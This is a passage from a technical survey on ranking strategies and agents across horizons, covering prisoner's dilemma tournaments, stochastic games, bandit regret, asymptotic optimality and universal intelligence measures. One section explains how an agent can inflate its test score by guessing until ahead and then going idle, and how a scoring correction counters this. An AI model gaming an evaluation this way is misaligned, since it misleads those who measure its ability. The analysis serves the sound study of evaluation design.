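They also added newer strategies to the original field. With one to four of these added, tit for tat won between 61% and 85% of nearly 79 million simulated tournaments. In a field of 272 strategies, however, programs trained by machine learning took most of the top places, and the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. These were all round-robin tournaments, so they do not test Axelrod's simulation over generations.

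Tit for tat also did worse when each move had a 1% chance of being the opposite of what the player intended. It fell below Borufsen's program, which came tenth among the original entries. When two tit for tat players meet, one mistake sets off alternating retaliation, and another can turn this into constant mutual defection. At this error rate, each player's expected reward falls from about 2.9 in round 10 to 2.6 in round 50 and 2.27 in round 200. It tends to 2.25, the average of the four possible rewards, however rare the errors are. Two players who always try to cooperate would expect about 2.99 in every round. Tit for tat's weakness is therefore hard to see in short matches.

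The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* describes a study of 195 strategies. Knight and colleagues' advice depends partly on the length of the match. They recommend being nice if the match is long or free of errors, and retaliating readily if it is short.

### Three ways to value endless play

If players do not discount future rewards, theorists usually judge endless play by the limit of its average reward or by overtaking. Aumann and Shapley proved folk theorems using the limit of averages in the 1970s, and Rubinstein did so using overtaking in 1979. Roughly, these theorems state that completely patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold that player to. In the prisoner's dilemma this minimum is 1 per round, which a player can secure by always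 defecting. The threats that sustain these outcomes are credible because carrying them out is in the players' interest. Marinacci reports that a companion paper derives such theorems from conditions on preferences, without choosing a formula for valuing endless play.

The criteria can still disagree about whether a particular pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Suppose two players agree to cooperate. The first time either player breaches the agreement, both defect for k rounds and then return to cooperation. After a second breach, both defect forever. The player who commits the first breach gains 2 points at once and loses 2 points in each of the k punishment rounds.

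| k | Change in rewards from one breach | Limit of averages | Overtaking | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium | Not an equilibrium for any γ |
| 1 | +2, −2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium for any γ |
| 2 | +2, −2, −2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium if γ is at least 0.618 |

With k = 0, the gain of 2 disappears in the long-run average but puts the player's total permanently ahead of what cooperating would have earned. With k = 1, a later loss of 2 cancels that lead, but a player who discounts at all gives the earlier gain more weight than the later loss. The discounted gain is 2 − 2γ, which is positive for every γ below 1, so greater patience never completely removes the temptation. With k = 2, the breach brings no net discounted gain if γ + γ² is at least 1. A second breach loses the player 2 in every later round and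 brings no net gain under any of the three criteria if γ is at least 1/2.

None of these agreements is an equilibrium if the players know which round is last, however distant it is. So as the game gets longer, its equilibria don't approach those of the endless game. This is because the one-round prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium. Benoît and Krishna showed in 1985 that if the one-round game has several equilibria with different enough payoffs for each player, players can sustain cooperation in a long game with a known end.

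### One strategy for every long game

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. A zero-sum stochastic game is like an MDP with two opposed decision-makers, whose actions determine the reward and the next state. Its value at horizon T is the highest average reward per step that the first player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. The strategy that guarantees this value may differ for each T.

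A game has a uniform value v if, for every margin ε > 0, each player has a single strategy that secures v to within ε at all long horizons. The first player's strategy must guarantee at least v − ε in every game longer than some T₀ and for every discount factor above some γ₀. The second player's strategy must hold the first player to at most v + ε in all these games. Discounted totals here are multiplied by 1 − γ to make them comparable with averages.

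The problem is simpler if the players take turns, see everything and face no randomness. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) uses the known result that each player in such a game has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state, both for discounted totals and for long-run averages. When both players use such strategies, play ends in a repeating cycle. Every known deterministic method of finding these strategies can take exponentially long in the worst case. The paper proves that after small random changes to the rewards, the expected running time of a standard method grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

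Simultaneous moves can make such simple strategies useless. The best-known example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957 and Blackwell and Ferguson solved in 1968. In each round the second player chooses 0 or 1, and the first player tries to predict the choice, earning 1 if correct and 0 if not. Play continues this way until the first player predicts 1. The result of that round then repeats forever, so the first player earns 1 in every later round if the prediction was correct and 0 if it was wrong.

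The value is 1/2 at every horizon and every discount factor. The second player can keep the first player's expected payoff to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in each round. If the first player knows that n rounds remain, the best policy is to predict 1 with probability 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows. The limit of these strategies is never to predict 1, which is again a bad strategy because it earns nothing against an opponent who always chooses 1.

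Predicting 1 with the same positive probability in every round does not work either. If the opponent always chooses 0, the first player will eventually predict 1 and earn nothing from then on. Varying the probability by round also fails, because an opponent who knows the schedule can choose 0 until there is almost no chance that the first player will later predict 1 for the first time, and then choose 1 forever.

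Blackwell and Ferguson's solution uses the opponent's record. Let k be the number of times the opponent has chosen 0 minus the number of times the opponent has chosen 1. The first player picks a whole number N in advance and predicts 1 with probability

1/(k + N + 1)².

If the opponent mostly chooses 0, the first player scores well and becomes less likely to risk predicting 1. If the opponent mostly chooses 1, the first player becomes more likely to predict 1, and is certain to do so once k reaches −N. This strategy guarantees a long-run average of at least N/(2(N + 1)), which is 0.45 for N = 9 and 0.495 for N = 99, but no strategy guarantees exactly 1/2 in the endless game.

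A finite MDP always has a Blackwell-optimal policy that needs no memory, but in the Big Match, which is also finite, the first player must keep track of the past to play near-optimally. Neither a round counter nor a finite memory is enough by itself, but Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman later proved that a counter combined with two memory states is.

Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value, provided that the players observe the state and each other's past actions. In their strategy, the player acts at each step as if discounting future rewards, but keeps adjusting the discount factor, becoming more patient after earning well and less patient after earning badly. Because the strategy sets the discount factor, a judge doesn't need to choose one. The judge must still accept a small margin ε, and the game length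 needed for the guarantee to hold depends on that margin.

The theorem does not extend to all zero-sum games. In 2013, Vigeral constructed a game with four states and infinitely many actions whose value does not converge as T grows or as γ approaches 1. In 2016, Ziliotto published an example with seven states and two actions per player, in which the players see only signals about the state. Its discounted value does not converge either, which disproved a conjecture Mertens made in the 1980s. In these games, what the best play can achieve keeps changing as the players become more patient, so there is no uniform value, meaning no single number that is close to the value for every sufficiently patient player.

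### How the other players affect the ranking

The uniform value ranks strategies by what they guarantee, so a judge does not need to know the opponent. Outside zero-sum games, this standard can miss large differences between strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, constant defection guarantees 1 per round, and tit for tat guarantees a total at most one point lower. Both therefore guarantee a long-run average of 1, even though two tit for tat players would earn 3 each per round. To distinguish the two strategies, a judge has to specify whom they play against.

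When w is above 1/2, no strategy is best against every opponent. A player facing an opponent that always defects does best to defect in the first round. But if the opponent cooperates until the player defects once and then defects forever, the player does best to cooperate from the start. The player has to make the first move before learning anything about the opponent, so no strategy can make the best first move against both.

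How a strategy ranks can depend on both the length of matches and the mix of opponents. Suppose a share c of opponents always cooperate, a share d always defect and a share t play tit for tat, and that matches last n rounds on average. A constant defector's expected score minus tit for tat's is then

2n(c − t) + d + 4t.

| Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
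| 40% | 40% | 20% | Constant defection at every match length |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | Tit for tat if n is above 5 |
| 0% | 40% | 60% | Tit for tat if n is above about 2.3 |

In very long matches, the winner no longer depends on their length, only on whether unconditional cooperators or tit for tat players are more common.

Tit for two tats defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. It would have won the first of Axelrod's tournaments if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th. Some programs in that tournament, such as Tester, exploited forgiving opponents by never defecting twice in a row.

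## Learning agents and measures of general intelligence

A learning agent has to act before it knows what works. Researchers therefore often look for a limit on how much it loses while it learns, and the most useful limits hold at every horizon T.

### Regret at every horizon

The standard test case is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. At each step the agent picks one of several options, and each option pays a random reward whose average the agent does not know. The agent's regret after T steps is

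R_T = Tμ* − E[S_T],

where μ* is the average reward of the best option.

Suppose there are two options. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, the other gives the same reward with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give nothing. Each choice of the worse option adds 0.1 to the regret. A simple agent tests both options equally often, then stays with whichever did better.

| Tests of each option | Regret at T = 1,000 | Regret at T = 1,000,000 |
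|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | about 7,700 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1,000 |

If the agent tests each option 100 times, it has about an 8% chance of settling on the worse one, which matters little over 1,000 steps but a great deal over a million. If it tests each option 10,000 times, a short evaluation will end before it finishes testing. The designer therefore has to know the horizon T to choose the number of tests.

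An anytime algorithm doesn't need to know T. The best-known example is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002. At step t it picks the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried that option. The second term grows slowly while the agent neglects an option, so the agent keeps returning to every option, but less and less often to bad ones. For the two options above, the regret is at most about 80 ln T + 0.4 at every T. This guarantee is weak at first. No agent can lose more than 0.1T here, so the formula adds nothing until T passes about 7,100. At a million steps it gives about 1,100, close to the 1,000 of the agent built for that length.

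The doubling trick turns an algorithm built for a known T into an anytime one. The agent runs the algorithm as if T were 1, then restarts it for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on. If the regret over a known T is at most c√T, the total over all the runs started by step T is at most

c(√1 + √2 + √4 + … + √2^m) ≤ 3.42 c√T,

where 2^m is the planned length of the current run, which is never more than T. Not knowing the horizon therefore multiplies the guaranteed limit by about 3.4 at worst. Part of the price is that the agent forgets what it has learned at each restart.

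Doubling the length of each run works less well when the original regret is at most c ln T, because the summed bound then grows like (ln T)². Squaring the length instead, from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and so on, keeps the total regret within 4c ln T. Besson and Kaufmann compared such schedules in 2018 and found that doubling preserves √T regret bounds but not logarithmic ones.

### Why low regret does not pick a winner

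If two agents face the same benchmark, their regrets differ by the same amount as their expected totals, with the sign reversed. Ranking them by regret at T is therefore the same as ranking them by S_T, so every reversal described so far can still occur.

For example, one agent might pick the worse option at every square-numbered step, and another might pick it only for the first 50 steps. The first agent's regret is 0.1 times the number of squares up to T, and the second's stops growing at 5. Both average 0.6 in the long run. The first is level or ahead through step 2,600, after which the second leads. If the second agent picked the worse option for the first 500 steps instead, it would take the lead only after about 250,000 steps.

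The choice of benchmark can do more harm when the environment reacts to the agent. Regret is commonly measured against the best single action in hindsight, assuming the environment would have behaved the same way. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates earns 3 a round. Always defecting would have earned 5 a round if the opponent had still cooperated every time, so the cooperator's regret is 2 a round. A player who always defects earns 5 once and then 1 a round, but has no regret, because cooperating against the same moves would have earned less. Over any horizon of three or more rounds, the cooperator therefore earns more in total but has higher regret. In 2012 Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed policy regret, which takes the environment's reactions into account.

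Even with that repair, no agent can be guaranteed low regret if the first mistake is permanent. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that it cannot tell apart. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a reward of 0. Whatever strategy the agent uses, its expected regret over T steps is at least T/2 for one of the two arrangements of the doors.

### Optimal in the end

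Asymptotic optimality avoids this problem by ignoring reward the agent has already lost. At each step, it compares the agent's expected future reward with the most that any policy could obtain from the agent's present position. Lattimore and Hutter studied two versions in 2011, a strong one that requires this shortfall to shrink to zero and a weak one that requires only its running average to do so.

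*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) lists the strong version as impossible across all computable environments, citing the 2011 paper. In a small example of the difficulty, a safe option gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. A second option gives 0, but in some versions of the environment it gives 1 from an unknown step onwards. The judge discounts rewards at γ = 0.9 and scales the weights to add up to 1.

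1. Suppose the second option never pays and the agent goes on testing it forever. At each test its shortfall is at least 0.05, so the shortfall does not shrink to zero.
2. Suppose instead that the agent stops testing after some step. It would also stop in a version where the second option begins to pay later, and its shortfall there is 0.5 forever.

The agent can still meet the weak version by testing at square-numbered steps, because the tests become so rare that their average cost vanishes.

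The impossibility argument applies to deterministic agents, whose choices involve no chance. An agent that instead tests at step t with probability 1/t is certain to keep testing indefinitely, but its expected shortfall still shrinks to zero. In 2019 Cohen, Catt and Hutter built a randomising agent that meets the strong version in every computable environment, provided its effective horizon stays bounded.

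Irreversible mistakes limit the value of either version. An agent that has walked through the wrong door has a shortfall of zero, since nothing it could do now would earn more. It therefore counts as asymptotically optimal, as does an agent that chose the right door and earns 1 more at every step. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can satisfy the weak version by steering into traps, where the best policy is simple and the rewards may be very low. They also note that the known agent with this property has to explore in ways it expects to greatly reduce its reward or be extremely dangerous.

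Cohen and colleagues later proved that this danger is general. Under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every environment will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become unable to act effectively. This is because the agent eventually tests everything, including actions that cannot be undone. The usual assumption that the environment is ergodic rules out such irreversible actions.

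### One number for all environments

A judge who wants to rank agents in general needs to combine their results in many environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The sum covers every computable environment μ that meets the reward condition described below. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment whose program is ten bits longer therefore has about a thousandth of the weight. This weighting favours agents that look for simple explanations first. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the definition of Υ can't be used as a practical test.

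V raises the question of the horizon. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that averages 0.2 for 80 steps while it explores and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer takes the lead at step 641, and after 1,000 steps the totals are 900 and 936. They say that which agent is better depends on how one values near and distant rewards.

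A discount factor γ would determine which agent wins, but the result would depend on the value chosen. The explorer wins if γ is above about 0.9983, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 415 steps. Legg and Hutter reject this solution because of Hutter's objection that every fixed horizon is too short for some task, and because they want a single definition of intelligence instead of a family that varies with γ.

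They find a power discount, which gives step i a weight of 1/i², more promising. But these weights penalize the explorer heavily if the judge counts from step 1. The first 80 steps get more than 99% of the total weight, so the explorer scores about 0.21 against 0.9.

Legg and Hutter finally choose to drop discounting and limit the environments instead. They allow only environments in which no agent can collect a total reward of more than 1. V is then an undiscounted sum that is always finite. They write that the rewards now have the time preference "already factored in".

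This was a change from Hutter's earlier approach. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the agent a large but finite lifetime of m steps and defines the best agent as the one with the highest total reward over those steps. Hutter kept m finite because the limit as m goes to infinity might not exist.

### Where the cap puts the discounting

Hernández-Orallo, in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, objects that the cap on total reward only moves the discount function into the environments. Dividing the reward at step i by 2^i makes an environment obey the cap, but this amounts to discounting at γ = 1/2. Summing over all capped environments is then much like choosing a discount function at random, with simpler ones more likely.

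Legg and Hutter's own examples support the objection. In one, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a reward of 2^(−k−4) at step k, or climb for no reward and earn 2^(−k) on the way down. The example shows why an agent should look two steps ahead, but the rewards halve at every step, so an agent that spent its first ten steps working out how the slide operates would have only about a thousandth of the available reward left to earn. Hernández-Orallo considers this typical because in most capped environments the first actions, which an agent takes while still exploring, count for far more than the rest. Legg and Hutter name geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to enforce the cap.

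The objection does not apply to every capped environment. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 when the agent solves a puzzle and no other reward. It satisfies the cap without discounting, so an agent that takes a million steps scores as much as one that takes ten. The cap also does not guarantee that a best policy exists. Hutter's task of choosing when to collect a single growing reward satisfies the cap but has no best policy. The measure therefore applies a mixture of time preferences, from extreme impatience to none, and the mixture depends on how short the programs for the different environments are.

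Researchers made the horizon explicit when they tried to turn the definition into a test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) used randomly generated programs in a very small programming language as environments. They had no practical way to tell whether a program would respect the cap. They considered geometric discounting but rejected it for this purpose because it gives the least weight to the later steps, when the agent has probably learned the most. Instead, they added up undiscounted rewards over trials of a fixed length and plotted each agent's score against that length.

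### Seven students and an agent that stops

Agents also differ in speed, so an evaluator must choose the unit of the horizon as well as its length. Hernández-Orallo imagines students who work through similar exercises for half an hour without knowing when the test will end. Each student receives a new exercise after answering the previous one. The table gives his results for the first six students, with a compromise score equal to the number of right answers divided by the square root of the number of exercises.

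| Student | Exercises done | Right | Share right | Compromise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 42 | 18 | 43% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 4,000,000 | 4,000 | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 25 | 13 | 52% | 2.6 |

Students 4 and 5 answer at random. Student 5 has the most right answers, student 3 has the highest share of right answers, and student 2 has the highest compromise score. Hernández-Orallo notes that a sufficiently fast guesser can beat everyone on any measure that rewards speed. Under the compromise score, student 5 would come first after about 7.7 million exercises.

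Averaging over exercises removes the advantage of fast guessing, but it still rewards the seventh student, who guesses quickly until an answer is right and then stops working. Hernández-Orallo studies this behaviour in balanced environments, where rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a random agent's expected reward is 0. An agent that guesses until its average is positive, then does nothing, keeps that positive average at every later time. If each guess earns 1 or −1 with equal chances, and the agent is fast enough, its expected average is π/2 − 1, or about 0.57. This is higher than the 0.5 average of an agent that gets three quarters of its answers right, even though the guessing agent has learned nothing.

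The trick works because the agent chooses its own stopping point. Hernández-Orallo's correction counts fewer actions the longer an agent has been idle. If the agent has taken n actions, the last of them at time t, and the test ends at time τ, the judge averages only the first

n* = ⌊n · t/τ⌋

rewards. Suppose an agent takes ten actions in the first minute and then stops. If the test lasts two minutes, only its first five rewards count, and if it lasts five minutes, only the first two. After more than ten minutes none count, and the score is zero. Hernández-Orallo proves that in balanced environments no random agent can keep a positive score in the limit by stopping.

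An agent can still gain by pausing at the right moments, and he concludes that a judge must accept timing as part of an agent's behaviour. The correction also penalises agents whose problems get much harder as they go on, because they take longer between actions.

The corrected average makes the score at each τ harder to abuse, but the ranking still depends on τ. Legg and Hutter's two agents, working at the same steady speed, average 0.9 and 0.36 after 100 steps, but 0.9 and 0.936 after 1,000. Hernández-Orallo wants a longer test to be more reliable. That is reasonable if the agents' abilities stay the same, but if they learn at different speeds, a longer test partly measures something different from a shorter one.

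### Which programs count as short

The weights in Υ depend on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure the length of an environment's program. For data compression or sequence prediction, this choice changes the result by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no similar bound holds for ranking agents.

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Which environments count as simple depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. If AIXI is scored using the same machine it was built on, it gets the highest possible score. But one can choose a machine that makes a particular environment very simple, such as one that gives no further reward to any agent that departs from a given policy. An AIXI built on this machine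 follows the policy as long as it expects some reward from doing so. Because it never departs from the policy, it never learns that departing would be safe. Its score on a different machine can then be almost as low as any agent's.

Changing the judge's machine, which sets the weight of each environment, is just as effective. Suppose 99.9% of the weight falls on an environment in which the first action leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. Leike and Hutter show that any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine.

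More time does not correct a bad choice of machine, because an agent that discounts has to start exploiting what it knows before it has explored enough. For an agent whose rewards count only during its first m steps, Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which all policies tie. The machine scrambles the agent's actions in every possible way and weights each way equally. The construction works only for that m, so the tie is no longer guaranteed if this lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

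Their version of Υ uses an explicit discount function instead of the cap, which makes the hidden horizon easy to calculate. An agent can copy a better one for k steps using a table of responses, then repeat a single action forever. Its score differs from the better agent's by at most the share of the discount weight that falls after step k. Copying 90 steps is enough to bring the scores within 0.01 of each other at γ = 0.95, and copying 459 steps is enough at γ = 0.99. With that second discount, the measure therefore cannot clearly separate a general learner from an agent that stops adapting after step 459.

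Hutter also applies the idea of simplicity to time, with a universal discount that gives step k a weight of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints k. The weights have a finite sum, and apart from a constant factor, no computable discount function with a finite sum gives more weight to distant steps. No computable function of age bounds the effective horizon at every age. But the weights do not fall steadily. Step 1,000,000 counts for more than most steps around 500,000, because a shorter program prints it. A judge who adopts these weights has to choose a reference machine instead of a discount rate.

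### Letting the environments vote

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, replaces a numerical score with an election in which each environment is a voter. An environment votes for the agent that earns more total reward in it, however small the margin. An ultrafilter determines which sets of environments are large enough to decide the election, which produces a complete and transitive ranking.

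Alexander argues that discounting later rewards, which some readers might expect, involves many arbitrary choices with no known connection to intelligence. He describes the ultrafilter as a "master-parameter" that contains all of these choices. For instance, it could favour environments whose rewards taper off exponentially.

However, this ultrafilter selects among environments, not horizons. Each environment's rewards must add up to a finite total for every agent, so they already include a time preference before the vote. Suppose the voters are copies of one task that differ only in the discount factor built into their rewards, which is 1/2 for the first, 2/3 for the second, 3/4 for the third and so on. The late starter B, with a delay of ten steps, beats the steady agent A in all but the first 13. B therefore wins under any ultrafilter that gives no finite set of voters control, in agreement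 with Blackwell's criterion. For the streaky agent and the agent that earns 0.5 at every step, the votes keep alternating in long blocks between the two. Blackwell's criterion does not rank these two agents, and Alexander's result depends on the ultrafilter.

Alexander accepts that different electorates can rank the same two agents differently, and suggests that the electorates may measure different kinds of intelligence. The method also ignores a great deal of evidence. Alexander proves that an agent that behaves like A in some environments and like B in all others must tie with A or with B, because only one of the two groups of environments can be decisive.

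### Goals that only rank states

Some goals only rank states of the world and provide no rewards to add up or discount. A 2024 post from the AI Safety Camp research programme argues that defining "the best optimiser" in this setting requires a stopping time, a convergence test or a quantile.

Consider three agents and nine states, labelled from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). The labels show only the order.

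| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast agent | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Stays at 5 |
| Slow agent | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Stays at 6 |
| Restless agent | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 | Keeps alternating |

Choosing a stopping time always gives an answer, but the top-ranked agent depends on the time chosen. The restless agent comes first at step 1, the fast one at step 2 and the slow one at step 4.

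Ranking the agents by the states in which they settle puts the slow agent above the fast one without specifying T. The restless agent never settles, so this method cannot rank it. A judge watching the agents must also decide when one has settled. If three identical states in a row are enough, the judge stops the fast agent at step 4 and the slow one at step 6, as intended. But the judge would fail an agent that stayed in state 1 for three steps and then rose to state 9, so the length of the required pause acts as a horizon.

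A quantile can apply to time or to states. A quantile over time is the state that an agent matches or exceeds for a given share of its steps in the long run. A quantile over states sets a target, such as the best five of the nine, and the comparison is which agent reaches it first.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| State matched or exceeded 75% of the time | Slow (6), fast (5), restless (3) |
| State matched or exceeded 25% of the time | Restless (8), slow (6), fast (5) |
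| First to reach one of the best five states | Restless, fast, slow |
| First to reach one of the best four states | Restless, slow; the fast agent never does |

Both uses replace the choice of T with the choice of a percentage, and changing the percentage can reverse the ranking. The rule about time also fails if the long-run shares do not exist. For example, an agent that alternates between two states in runs of doubling length, like the streaky agent, has no long-run share for either state. The rule about targets does not account for whether the agent stays at a target after reaching it.

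Some pairs of agents can be ranked without any of the three additions. The slow agent is in a better state than the fast one at every step from the fourth on, and this eventual lead is enough to rank it higher. An eventual lead can be enough even if neither agent settles, as when one alternates between states 9 and 4 while the other alternates between 8 and 3. The restless agent remains unranked against the other two. Average overtaking relies on the average lead, which a judge cannot calculate without numbers.

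Counting how often each agent is ahead does not solve the problem either, because the comparisons can be circular. Suppose agent A repeats the states 1, 2, 3, agent B repeats 2, 3, 1, and agent C repeats 3, 1, 2, where higher is better. Then B is ahead of A two thirds of the time, C is ahead of B two thirds of the time, and A is ahead of C two thirds of the time.
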